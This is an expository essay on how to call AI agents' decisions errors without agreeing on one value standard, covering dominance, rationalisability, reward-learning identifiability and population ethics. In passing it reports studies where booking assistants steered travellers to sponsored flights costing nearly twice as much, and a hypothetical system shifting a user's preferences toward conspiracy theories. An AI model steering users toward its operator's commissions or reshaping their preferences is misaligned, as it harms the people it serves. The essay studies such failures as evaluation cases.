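# Judging AI Decisions as Errors Without Agreeing on the Right Values

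## What counts as an error when values are disputed

Judging a decision normally requires a standard, meaning a view of what the decision was for and how much each good or bad result should count. People often disagree about the standard, but they can still agree that a decision was a mistake if another option does better on every standard any of them would accept. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have developed several tests to identify such mistakes, and researchers now run some of them on AI systems that shop, book travel and give advice.

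Suppose a client asks an AI agent to book a train journey. The agent finds two tickets for the same train, with the same seat class and refund terms, one for £90 and one for £140. It buys the £140 ticket. Anyone who would rather the client have more money than less will call that a mistake. For the next trip, the agent can choose between a four-hour train at £140 and a six-hour train at £90, and it books the slower one. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much the client values their time. The agent chose badly only if saving two hours is worth more than £50 to the client.

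### Decision problems, utility functions and partial orders

A *decision problem* consists of a set of options, the facts the chooser may be uncertain about, and the result of each option under each way those facts could turn out. Jessica Hullman's *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when it may rain. An *outcome* is one such result, for instance getting wet, or arriving after six hours having spent £90.

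A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. For the trains a simple one is

u(price, hours) = −price − v × hours,

where v is the value of an hour in pounds. With v = 10 the slow train scores −150 and the fast one −180, so the slow train wins. With v = 40 the scores are −330 and −300, and the fast train wins. Between the two tickets for the same train, v drops out of the comparison and the cheaper ticket is ahead by 50 whatever an hour is worth.

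When outcomes are uncertain, the comparison uses *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If the slow train has a one-in-ten chance of arriving three hours late, its expected journey time is 6.3 hours, and at v = 10 its expected utility falls from −150 to −153.

The *admissible utility functions* are the ones that the evaluators agree not to rule out. (In statistics, "admissible" instead describes a decision rule that no other rule dominates.) For the trains, the evaluators might admit every function of the form above with v between 5 and 60. If they rank one option above another only when all the admissible functions do, they get a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. The £90 ticket ranks above the £140 ticket for the same train. The slow and fast trains stay unranked because their order at v = 10 is the reverse of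 their order at v = 40. The ranking depends on which functions the evaluators admit. If they had admitted only values of v between 30 and 60, the fast train would have ranked above the slow one.

Working with a set of utility functions in this way answers a common objection to formal decision theory, that nobody can agree on which one to use. Hullman suggests examining the results across a whole class of utility functions or comparing a few plausible candidates. Hullman adds that anyone who calls a decision good or bad has already assumed a decision problem, and that formal methods only make the assumption visible.

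*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a harder version of the objection. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, it argues that values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, in which case any single utility function imposes a complete ranking where none exists. The paper considers incomplete rankings a real improvement on optimising a single number. That seems right, and even someone who thinks every individual utility function misdescribes human values can use incomplete rankings, because the method doesn't require any utility function in the set to be the true one.

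### Dominated choices and records that fit no aim

An option is *dominated* when a single alternative, or a random mixture of alternatives, beats it under every admissible utility function. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, loosely describe the general idea as one option being better than another "regardless of some specifics". Depending on the application, these specifics may be a person's attitude to risk or a player's beliefs about what the other players will do. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), where the unknown is the state of the world, an act is dominated if another act does at least as well in every state and strictly better in at least one, and a chooser should never take a dominated act.

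Shopping agents provide the plainest examples. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and showed models eight listings that were identical except that one cost less. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 bought a more expensive copy in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o did so in 25%. Failures were much rarer when the discount was 10%. These purchases were errors on any view of the value of money except indifference to it. Dominance shows which option is better but not by how much, and many of these errors were trivial because a missed 1% discount on a mousepad costs pennies.

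A series of choices can also be faulted even when each choice could be right on its own. Suppose that on Monday the agent pays £140 for the four-hour train when the six-hour train costs £90. On Tuesday, for the same client and the same trip, the fast train has dropped to £100, and the agent books the slow one at £90. Monday's booking implies that the fast train at £140 is at least as good as the slow train at £90, and Tuesday's implies that the slow train at £90 is at least as good as the fast train at £100. Together, they imply that the fast train is at least as good at £140 as at £100. No utility function that gives any value to saving money is consistent with both bookings.

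A record of choices is *rationalisable* if at least one admissible utility function, with beliefs that the data allow, would have produced all of it. The Monday and Tuesday bookings fail that test, provided nothing else changed between them. (A client with a Monday deadline would explain everything.)

Evaluators use "admissible" in two senses. When they judge whether a choice was dominated, the admissible utility functions are standards they could accept on the client's behalf. When they judge whether a record can be rationalised, the admissible utility functions are aims the agent might have had, which can include some that nobody would endorse. If evaluators used the narrower set of standards for both judgements, a single dominated choice would automatically make the whole record unrationalisable. With a wider set of possible aims, a record can contain a dominated choice and still be rationalisable,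 or be unrationalisable without containing one.

An agent that always buys the most expensive ticket is perfectly consistent but has a bad aim. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) describe a human equivalent in *Who Is (More) Rational?*. In their experiment, 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts, knowing that a random draw would pay out one account or the other with equal probability. The exchange rate between the accounts varied across decisions. Someone who puts everything into account x every time behaves exactly as if only x mattered, and so passes any consistency test. Yet when the options range from 50 points in x to 100 points in y, that person chooses an even chance of 50 points over an even chance of 100. Choi and colleagues think it reasonable to treat such choices as errors "regardless of risk attitudes". Only 29 of their subjects almost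 always put everything into the same account, so the pattern is rare in people, but it shows that having a bad aim is a separate fault from being inconsistent.

The Monday and Tuesday bookings illustrate the opposite case, since each was best for some admissible value of time and only the combination was an error.

Both faults have turned up separately in language models. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models in three simulated deployments without marking either option as correct. In one, a customer asks a financial firm's onboarding agent about data policies. The agent's instructions favour linking to the online policy, but the customer plainly wants a direct answer, so both options are defensible. The researchers then added facts that made everyone favour the same option. In some trials, for example, the firm's legal team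 reports errors in the internal documents and the customer asks to read the policy online.

In the open version of this dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, and it kept disclosing them in cases where everyone involved wanted the link instead. Its score implies that it chose the agreed option in about 71% of the trials that had one. Disclosure was the agreed option in half of those trials, so if the misses fell mostly in the other half, as the transcripts suggest, the model ignored a unanimous request more often than not. GPT-5.4 chose the agreed option every time there was one, but in the open version its answers varied between runs and with morally irrelevant changes in wording.

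Libert and colleagues concede that their added facts build in disputable judgements about who counts as a stakeholder and whose permission is legitimate. GPT-5.4's switching between disclosing and linking is also weaker evidence of error than the train bookings, because an agent that is indifferent between the two options can let the wording decide without contradicting itself. The Monday and Tuesday bookings would be contradictory even if the agent were indifferent in both choices.

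Whether a choice counts as an error also depends on what the description of an outcome includes. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, showing each pair in both orders. Five models chose the hotel listed first in 88% to 100% of cases. Their choices are close to perfectly consistent if an agent may want whichever hotel is listed first, but if the admissible aims concern only hotels and prices, each of these models ranked the same two hotels in opposite ways.

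Some people might reject consistency itself as a value. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that preferences, "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error", but added that in a subtler sense they can. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this subtler sense by asking people whether they wanted rules such as transitivity (whoever picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C) to make choices for them. About 85% did, against about 10% for deliberately perverse versions of the same rules. When the subjects' own choices then broke a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choice in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they left the contradiction unresolved.

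This evidence is decent support for calling many violations mistakes by the chooser's own standards. But agreement was noticeably short of unanimous, and the evidence concerns people choosing between lotteries. An AI agent may have no considered opinion to consult, in which case the rule's authority has to come from the people the agent serves.

### Why evaluators of AI systems would want such verdicts

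People with a stake in how AI systems behave do not share a standard for judging them, and in 2026 one such disagreement reached court. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounts how Anthropic refused to let its models carry out mass surveillance of Americans or kill without human control, while the Pentagon demanded that it allow every lawful use and labeled the company a security risk. A judge later barred the administration from enforcing rules meant to cut Anthropic off from federal work, finding that it had punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The ruling limits what a government may do to a developer it disagrees with, but it does not settle which of them had the better view of what the models should do. A legislature in the United States cannot easily impose an answer either, because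 regulating the documents in which developers write down their models' values raises First Amendment problems, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*.

Averaging everyone's preferences doesn't remove the problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that current training methods aim at the average human preference and so obscure legitimate differences between people and groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) similarly criticizes compressing conflicting viewpoints into one score, and proposes using several scoring functions instead.

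In Kireyev's hotel booking study, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393 on identical tasks. A benchmark that rewarded low prices would favour GPT-5.4, but one that put enough weight on guest reviews could reverse the order, so choosing a scoring rule means taking a side on how much each should matter. The 20 models with reliable estimates paid between $68 and $1,071 for one extra point of review score, all above the range that Kireyev found in studies of human bookers. That difference doesn't show that the models are wrong, because a traveller can care a great deal about reviews without making an error, and Kireyev uses the human range as a plausibility check rather than as the correct value.

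A verdict of dominance doesn't require choosing among the admissible standards, but it does require deciding whose standards to admit. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a case similar to the ticket example. A system prompt suggested, but did not require, that a flight-booking assistant favour airlines that pay its company a commission. The assistant then had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain this, because in a replication, *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations in ten open-source models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%.

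Recommending the sponsored flight is a dominated choice if only the traveller's interests count, but it may not be if the company's revenue counts too. At 20%, the highest commission that Wu and colleagues tested, a sponsored flight at twice the price earns the company about 40 pence for every extra pound the traveller pays. Recommending it is therefore better only if a pound to the company counts for at least two and a half times as much as a pound to the traveller. Most people would probably rule out a utility function with that weight. Ruling it out is a judgement about values, but one that is much easier to agree on than the exact value of a traveller's hour.

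The utility functions that evaluators admit affect which errors they can establish while they still disagree about values. They also affect how much of alignment evaluation, the work of checking whether AI systems act as people want them to, those errors cover.

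## Choosing the set of admissible utility functions

If evaluators admit every possible utility function, they can never call a choice a mistake. Consider the agent that paid £140 for a ticket when the same seat was on sale for £90. If its client cares about nothing, the client's utility function is constant, meaning it gives every outcome the same number, and the more expensive ticket is no worse. Buying the £140 ticket was even the only right choice under a utility function that gives 1 to buying that ticket and 0 to everything else. To find an error, evaluators have to rule out both functions, and they can't do that by watching the agent for longer.

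### Why every behaviour is optimal for some utility function

Researchers met this problem when trying to infer what people want from what they do. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program watches someone act and looks for a *reward function* (a rule that scores each step) whose total the person could have been maximising. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell pointed out that many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. They suggested picking the one that separates that behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. They also used a penalty that favours functions with rewards in only a few places, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These are rules of thumb, and the behaviour itself gives no reason to prefer the function they select. Adding assumptions until a single function fits is still a common response, according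 to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

Watching the same person in several environments can narrow the set of admissible utility functions. But Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no single experiment can exclude a constant reward. Someone indifferent to everything may behave in any way, including as a person with strong preferences would.

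All of this assumes that the person acts well by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They split behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and includes any biases. The agent that bought the £140 ticket might want cheap tickets and be bad at finding them, or want expensive tickets and be good at finding them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, so even complete knowledge of how a person would act in every situation does not determine their reward function.

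The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not reveal their values. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found two useless explanations that are about as simple as any can be. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless. In the other, the reward is for exactly the actions the person took, and the planner maximises immediate reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also leaves the behaviour unchanged and the explanation about equally simple, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. These results hold only for programming languages that are reasonable in a sense the paper defines. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a human being is more complicated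 than the useless ones. They conclude that anyone who infers preferences needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply.

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), made a similar point about advanced AI. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, so some people had inferred that a very capable AI would maximise expected utility and would therefore pursue goals in a dangerous way. Shah replied that every behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function, for instance

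U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The function gives the agent's actual behaviour a score of 1 at every step and any other behaviour a lower score. Even the contradictory train bookings on Monday and Tuesday are optimal under this function, because it scores each booking together with everything before it. The slow train on Tuesday is then a different outcome from the slow train on Monday, so the two bookings are no longer choices between the same options.

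Shah's critics mostly accept the logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes agents towards having goals. For judging errors, only the logical point matters. A function of Shah's kind fits every record, so an evaluator who wants to find faults must exclude it. The obvious reason to exclude it is that nobody wants an agent to do whatever it was going to do anyway.

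### Restrictions that make verdicts possible

The mildest useful restriction is that more of some agreed good is better. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses it to test whether a radar system behaves as though it maximises a utility function. He assumes that utility strictly rises with every component of the radar's response, which excludes the constant function that any response would maximise. For the train tickets, assuming that more money is strictly better is enough to make the £140 purchase an error. The restriction carries the value judgement that everyone concerned would always prefer more of the good, which is easy to accept for a client's money but much harder for the length of a chatbot's answers.

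Evaluators can also require *risk aversion*, which means that no gamble is better than receiving its average for certain. For example, a client might have to choose between £60 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. If utility is the square of the amount, the certain £60 scores 3,600 and the gamble averages 5,000, so the gamble ranks higher. Every risk-averse function that increases with money ranks the £60 higher. But the restriction excludes the utility function of a client who needs £100 to get home and so prefers the gamble, and it becomes a serious moral claim when the outcomes are lives. Someone who thinks each life counts equally will consider saving 50 people for certain and an even chance of saving 100 or none equally good.

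In some settings, requiring diminishing returns exposes no further errors. Krishnamurthy gives the example of a record of purchases made within budgets. By Afriat's theorem, if any increasing utility function fits such a record, then one with diminishing returns also fits it.

*Bounds on trade-off weights* limit how much of one good may compensate for a loss of another. Admitting only values of an hour between £5 and £60 is one such bound, and it assumes that anyone who values an hour outside that range can be ignored. A bound can settle a comparison that would otherwise stay open, as in this example adapted from *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions* (Aziz, Brandl and Brandt, 2015). Alice or Bob could do an unpleasant task, or they could leave it undone. Alice's utility is 0 if she does it, 1 if nobody does, and 1 + e if Bob does. Suppose all we know about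 e is that it lies between −1 and 1, which means that Alice cares less about whether Bob does the task than about avoiding it herself. Tossing a coin for the task gives her an average of (1 + e)/2, which is always below 1. The same goes for Bob, so both would rather leave the task undone than toss for it. If e could exceed 1, because Alice badly wants the task done by someone, she might prefer the coin toss, and we could no longer conclude that both would rather leave the task undone.

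Evaluators may also assume that labels, wording and position in a list have no value in themselves. They must assume this to fault the models in Kireyev's study that kept choosing the first hotel. The assumption depends on a view about which differences are superficial, even though it looks almost like a pure requirement of logic. For example, someone receiving an apology may care mostly about its wording.

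An exclusion restriction allows a feature to affect beliefs about the outcome but not how much the outcome is worth. For example, a train company's name is evidence about whether a train will be late, so an agent may reasonably avoid a company with a bad record. But if the evaluators assume that the client doesn't care about the name itself, the agent has no excuse for avoiding a company whose trains are just as punctual as other companies' and no more expensive. That assumption is a value judgement, and it would be false if the client were boycotting the company. The economist Ashesh Rambachan uses exclusion restrictions to look for mistakes in judges' bail decisions.

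### The price of a broad set

Evaluators lose verdicts with each restriction they drop, and the loss grows quickly with the number of criteria. Suppose they score two options on d criteria and admit any weights, including weights that put everything on one criterion. One option then dominates the other only if it wins on every criterion. If the scores are independent and each option is equally likely to win on each criterion, a given option wins on all of them with probability (1/2)^d. Either option could be the winner, so the chance of a verdict is 2^(1−d), which is 1/2 for two criteria, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. Ten AI systems make 45 pairs, so with ten independent criteria the expected number of pairs an evaluator can rank is about 0.09.

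Independence is a strong assumption. If an option that does well on one criterion tends to do well on others, verdicts are more common. With two criteria whose scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a verdict rises from 1/2 to 2/3. It falls to 1/3 with a correlation of −0.5, which is closer to the case where more of one good means less of another.

Bounds on the weights recover much of the loss. Suppose a new version of an assistant gains 3 points on accuracy and loses 2 on politeness. If accuracy has weight w and politeness has the remaining 1 − w, the overall change is

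3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2,

which is positive whenever w exceeds 0.4. Evaluators who disagree about w but all place it between 0.45 and 0.7 can agree that the new version is better, since the change is worth between 0.25 and 1.5 points to each of them. If they admit every weight from 0 to 1, the change could be worth anything from −2 to 3 and they have no verdict. When the differences on the two criteria are independent, normally distributed and equally spread, narrowing the weights from 0–1 to 0.45–0.7 raises the share of pairs with a verdict from 50% to about 85%.

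A weight means nothing until the units are fixed, however. If the evaluators had measured politeness on a scale ten times finer, the same loss would be 20 points and the threshold for w would move from 0.4 to about 0.87. People who agree on a range of weights without agreeing on the scales may not have agreed on anything. (Some criteria have an order but no meaningful units, and generalised stochastic dominance is one method designed to cope with them.)

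Evaluators can get the bounds from the people affected instead of inventing them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint and keeps every reward function that satisfies all of them, so further feedback can narrow the set but never widen it. In the train example, suppose the client says that the four-hour train at £140 was worth taking over the six-hour one at £90. An hour is then worth at least £25 to the client. If the client also says that £200 would have been too much for the four-hour train, an hour is worth at most £55.

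Now suppose the fast train costs £160 and the slow one £90. Paying the extra £70 to save two hours is worthwhile only if an hour is worth more than £35, so the admissible values, which run from £25 to £55, don't determine which train is better. Lazzati and Metelli would choose the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. The fast train loses the client at most £20, if an hour is worth £25, while the slow train could lose them £40, if an hour is worth £55, so they would choose the fast train. They call a figure like this £20 the "uninformativeness" of the feedback, because it measures how inadequate the client's answers still are for the decision. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't show that booking the slow train would be a mistake, because the slow train is the right choice for some admissible values of an hour.

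Their method cannot avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either. The client's answers imply limits of £25 and £55 only if the client judges their own interests correctly. If each answer might be wrong by up to £10, the limits become £20 and £60. Lazzati and Metelli's framework allows for such errors, but someone has to set their maximum size.

A broad set can also make an agent useless if the agent may act only when every utility function in the set agrees. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where people's preferences change, sometimes because an AI system changes them. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently never wants to see them, but he would always want to see them if the system turned him into a believer. No policy is best by both sets of preferences. Carroll and colleagues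 compared eight ways of defining good behaviour in such cases and found that each either permits influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be practical. Under some of them, doing nothing is the only optimal behaviour in many settings.

The formal description doesn't settle which of Bob's preferences belong in the set. Most people would refuse to admit the preferences he has when he believes in conspiracies. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the system's influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. If the system were encouraging Bob to take up a hobby he would come to love, his later preferences might deserve to be included.

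### Population ethics and rankings with gaps

The case for leaving options unranked is strongest where people's convictions contradict each other. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) draws on a series of proofs in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures containing different numbers of people. Four populations illustrate one of these proofs, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The welfare numbers are invented, and anything above zero is a life worth living.

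| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| W: 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| X: 1 million people at 101 and 199 million at 1 | 300 million | 1.5 |
| Y: 200 million people at 2 | 400 million | 2 |
| Z: 200 million people at 3 | 600 million | 3 |

Arrhenius's proof uses four conditions that many people find compelling. Making everyone better off while also adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse, so X is at least as good as W. Lowering the welfare of the best-off is worthwhile if it brings equality and raises enough of the worst-off, so Y is at least as good as X. If two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the population with the higher welfare is better, so Z is better than Y. Finally, some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, of people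 whose lives are barely worth living, so W is at least as good as Z. Together, these comparisons make W better than itself, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

Eckersley suggests two ways to live with this. One is that an AI system could use a partial order, which leaves some comparisons open. At least two of the four comparisons must stay open, because any three would settle the fourth. For example, if X is at least as good as W, Y is at least as good as X, and Z is better than Y, then Z is better than W.

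A set of just two utility functions, one that adds up everyone's welfare and one that averages it, achieves that minimum here. Both rank Z above Y and Y above X. They differ on whether X is better than W and whether W is better than Z. Each function on its own violates one of the four conditions, but the rankings they share violate none.

Eckersley's alternative is for the system to assign a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities is 1/4 or more. In general, when n conditions form a cycle like this, at least one has a 1/n or greater chance of being broken, however the probabilities are assigned.

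Eckersley considers and rejects several ways of keeping a complete ranking. Learning values from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, and exchange rates between total and average welfare run into the same contradictions. One could also give up a condition, as some philosophers do when they accept that a vast population of barely happy people could be best. Eckersley answers that there is too much uncertainty and too little political agreement about which condition to give up. That is a good reason for caution, but it rests on disagreement between people, not on the theorem. The theorem gives someone who has already rejected one of the conditions no reason to leave anything unranked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists Eckersley and Shah among the critics of the idea that a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences.

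A system that cannot rank two options still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking harder for an option that is clearly better. He concedes that none is ideal. A hospital allocating doctors' time can ask a committee, but it cannot do nothing, because that also leaves some patients untreated.

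### Whether the choice of set decides the matter

Choosing the set of admissible utility functions involves value judgments, since every restriction above does. A critic could therefore say that it is just specifying values under another name, but any evaluation involves value judgments. Jessica Hullman argues that if no ground truth can be defined for a situation, nobody should evaluate decisions in it.

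Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, found that researchers often fault people's decisions without having given them a well-defined problem to solve. Of the 46 studies they reviewed of people making decisions with help from AI, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in the decisions. Only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, to work out the best decision. If researchers don't tell people how their answers will be scored, different people will guess at different goals, and a low score may mean only that someone guessed wrong. Likewise, if nobody told the AI booking agent what an hour of the client's time was worth, it may have chosen a train that was bad for the client without reasoning badly.

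A set of utility functions commits evaluators to less than a single function does. Adding functions to a set can remove verdicts but can never create or reverse one. Two groups of evaluators whose sets share at least one function cannot reach opposite verdicts, because the shared function would have to rank the same two options in opposite orders. Groups whose sets don't overlap can reach opposite verdicts. For example, if one group values an hour at £5 to £20 and another at £30 to £60, they will disagree about whether to pay £50 extra to save two hours. They can still pool their sets and keep the verdicts that every function supports, such as the one against paying £140 for a £90 ticket.

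Evaluators can also vary the set and report where each verdict changes. For example, they can report that the new version of the assistant is better if accuracy has a weight above 0.4. Readers who disagree with the evaluators' bounds can then compare their own with that threshold, which they couldn't do with only a single overall score.

However, varying the weights will not reveal a value that the evaluators left out. If none of the admissible functions for the train journey includes carbon emissions, they all give emissions a weight of zero, whatever range the evaluators use for the value of an hour. A verdict can then look unanimous because no function in the set represents the values of the people who would have objected.

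## When an option is best for no one

Suppose an AI agent books a week's holiday for two friends, Ana and Ben. Ana gives a mountain lodge 10 points and a beach hotel 0, and Ben's scores are the reverse. Both give a city hotel 4, or 3 if they get a noisy room. The evaluators agree that the agent should maximise a weighted average of the friends' scores, but they disagree about how much each friend should count. They therefore allow any weight w from 0 to 1 on Ana's score.

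| Option | Ana | Ben | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mountain lodge | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B: beach hotel | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| C: city hotel | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D: city hotel, noisy room | 3 | 3 | 3 |

C beats D by one point for every w. Neither A nor B beats C for every w, because A scores less than C's 4 when w is below 0.4, and B does when w is above 0.6. But the scores of A and B always add up to 10, so the better of the two scores at least 5 and C is never the best option. A coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 for every w, so it beats C under every admissible utility function.

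Under fairly general conditions, an option is nobody's favourite exactly when some alternative is better by every standard. Being nobody's favourite sounds like the milder fault because many sensible compromises are nobody's favourite.

### Strict dominance, weak dominance and potential optimality

Cheng and Börgers use *situation* for whatever is in dispute, which here is the choice of utility function. An option is *strictly dominated*, the sense of dominance used so far, if a single alternative or a mixture does better in every situation. It is *weakly dominated* if the alternative or mixture does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. An option is *potentially optimal* if there is some situation in which no other option does better, even if others do equally well.

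A second lodge shows why weak dominance needs separate treatment. Ana likes it just as much as the first, but Ben likes it even less, at −1. The first lodge weakly dominates it, since the two tie when w = 1 and the first is ahead otherwise. Yet the second lodge is potentially optimal, because nothing beats it at w = 1, though choosing it can be justified only if Ben doesn't count at all. For convex sets of finite dimension, such as this one, Cheng and Börgers prove that an option is not weakly dominated exactly when it is optimal somewhere in the interior of the set, which here means at some w strictly between 0 and 1.

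### The equivalence and its proof

Under the theorem for strict dominance, some mixture of options strictly dominates an option exactly when that option is optimal in no situation. The theorem assumes finitely many options and a convex, compact set of situations on which utility is linear and continuous. Convexity means that if two utility functions are admissible, so is every weighted average of them. Compactness means, roughly, that the set has no missing edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. Linearity means that an option's score under a weighted average of two functions is the same weighted average of its two scores.

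The easier direction to prove is that an option is never best if a mixture of other options beats it in every situation. The mixture's score is an average of its options' scores, and an average can't be higher than everything that goes into it. So if the mixture beats option C in some situation, at least one option in the mixture must also beat C there.

The other direction has to produce a mixture from the mere fact that C is never best. In each situation, write down how far each alternative is ahead of C. Leaving out D, which is always a point behind, the leads of A and B are

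(10w − 4, 6 − 10w).

As w runs from 0 to 1, this pair traces a straight line on a graph from (−4, 6) to (6, −4). C is optimal only in the lower-left quarter of the graph, where neither lead is positive. Since C is never optimal, the line misses that quarter.

Convexity and linearity guarantee that the leads always form a shape without dents or holes, and compactness and continuity guarantee that the shape includes its edges. There is therefore a *separating hyperplane*, a flat boundary with the leads on one side and the lower-left quarter on the other. It is a straight line with two alternatives and a plane with three. Here the boundary could be the line where the two coordinates add up to 1, since the two leads add up to 2 and the coordinates of any point in the lower-left quarter add up to 0 or less.

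A flat boundary gives each alternative a weight, such that the weighted sum of the leads is positive in every situation. No weight can be negative. If one were, moving far enough down or to the left in the lower-left quarter would make the weighted sum as large as we like, and the quarter would cross the boundary. We can therefore rescale the weights to add up to 1 and treat them as probabilities. In the example, A and B each have probability 1/2, which is the coin toss, and its average lead over C is 1 point in every situation.

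This way of arguing comes from Peter Fishburn (1975), though the result is older. Abraham Wald proved a closely related theorem about statistical decisions in the 1940s, and David Pearce proved the version for games in 1984. In the lecture slides *Justifiability and Dominance*, Battigalli (2026) describes Pearce as the last person to discover the result.

Battigalli's own proof uses John von Neumann's theorem about two-player games, which also helps show why the coin toss matters. In the game, a critic of C names an alternative and a defender names the weight w. If the defender goes first, the defender's best choice is w = 0.5, and the critic wins by 1 point with either A or B. If the critic goes first and names A, the defender replies with w = 0 and C wins by 4 points. But if the critic names the coin toss, the critic wins by 1 point whatever weight the defender names. Von Neumann's theorem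 guarantees that the critic does equally well going first or second when mixtures are allowed.

### When nobody can toss the coin

Even if the agent isn't allowed to choose at random, someone could call C an error because, whatever the right weight is, either the lodge or the beach hotel would have been better by at least a point. An agent with a definite view about w would never need to choose at random. Battigalli shows that a mixture is optimal for someone with settled beliefs only if every option in it is also optimal, and the same holds for settled weights.

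Nobody can say which hotel the agent should have booked without siding with Ana or Ben. Even C has the support of a respectable rule, minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best one is smallest. C falls short by at most 6 points, while A and B can each fall short by 10, so the rule selects C if the agent can't toss a coin. If the agent can toss a coin between A and B, the rule selects the toss, whose expected shortfall is at most 5.

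So without the coin, booking C shows only that the agent wasn't maximising any admissible weighted average. To call that a mistake, the evaluators also have to hold that the agent should have settled on a weight. That requirement may be reasonable for an agent with clear instructions and time to ask questions, but it isn't part of what the evaluators agreed on.

The agent can often get the benefit of tossing a coin without tossing one. If it books ten holidays for the same friends, alternating between the lodge and the beach gives each friend 50 points in total, compared with 40 from ten city breaks. If it can divide the week between the two places, and half a stay is worth half the points, the divided week gives each friend 5 points. *Pure strategy dominance with quasiconcave utility functions* proves a general result of this kind. It assumes that any blend of two options is also an option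 and scores at least as well as the worse of the two. Under some technical conditions, if an option is never best, there is then a single alternative that always beats it, without any randomising.

People may also object to the coin toss itself. If leaving the holiday to chance lowers Ana's and Ben's scores by more than a point each, the coin toss scores below 4 and no longer beats C. Or an evaluator may think it unfair that the coin toss is certain to give one friend a miserable week. Scoring each outcome by the less happy friend's score gives C a 4 and both A and B a 0, so C is the best option. But this rule isn't a weighted average of the friends' scores, and the evaluators excluded it when they described their set of standards. Anyone who thinks C is a good compromise probably has a standard like this in mind, and should ask the evaluators to include it.

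### How attitudes to risk change the undominated set

Evaluators can reject D using only the friends' rankings, but to reject C they also need the sizes of the scores. They have to know that Ana would gain more by going from the city hotel to the lodge than she would lose by going from the city hotel to the beach.

*The comparative statics of dominance* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) identifies which changes to the scores enlarge or shrink the set of undominated options in every finite problem. Apart from degenerate cases, such as making all scores equal, the set is sure to grow or stay the same only if each person's scores change separately and each person becomes more risk-averse, or at least no less so. It is sure to shrink or stay the same only if each person's scores change separately and each person becomes less risk-averse, or at least no more so. *The Effect of Changes in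 Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (Weinstein, 2016) had already found that more risk aversion enlarges the set of strategies that rational players might use in a game.

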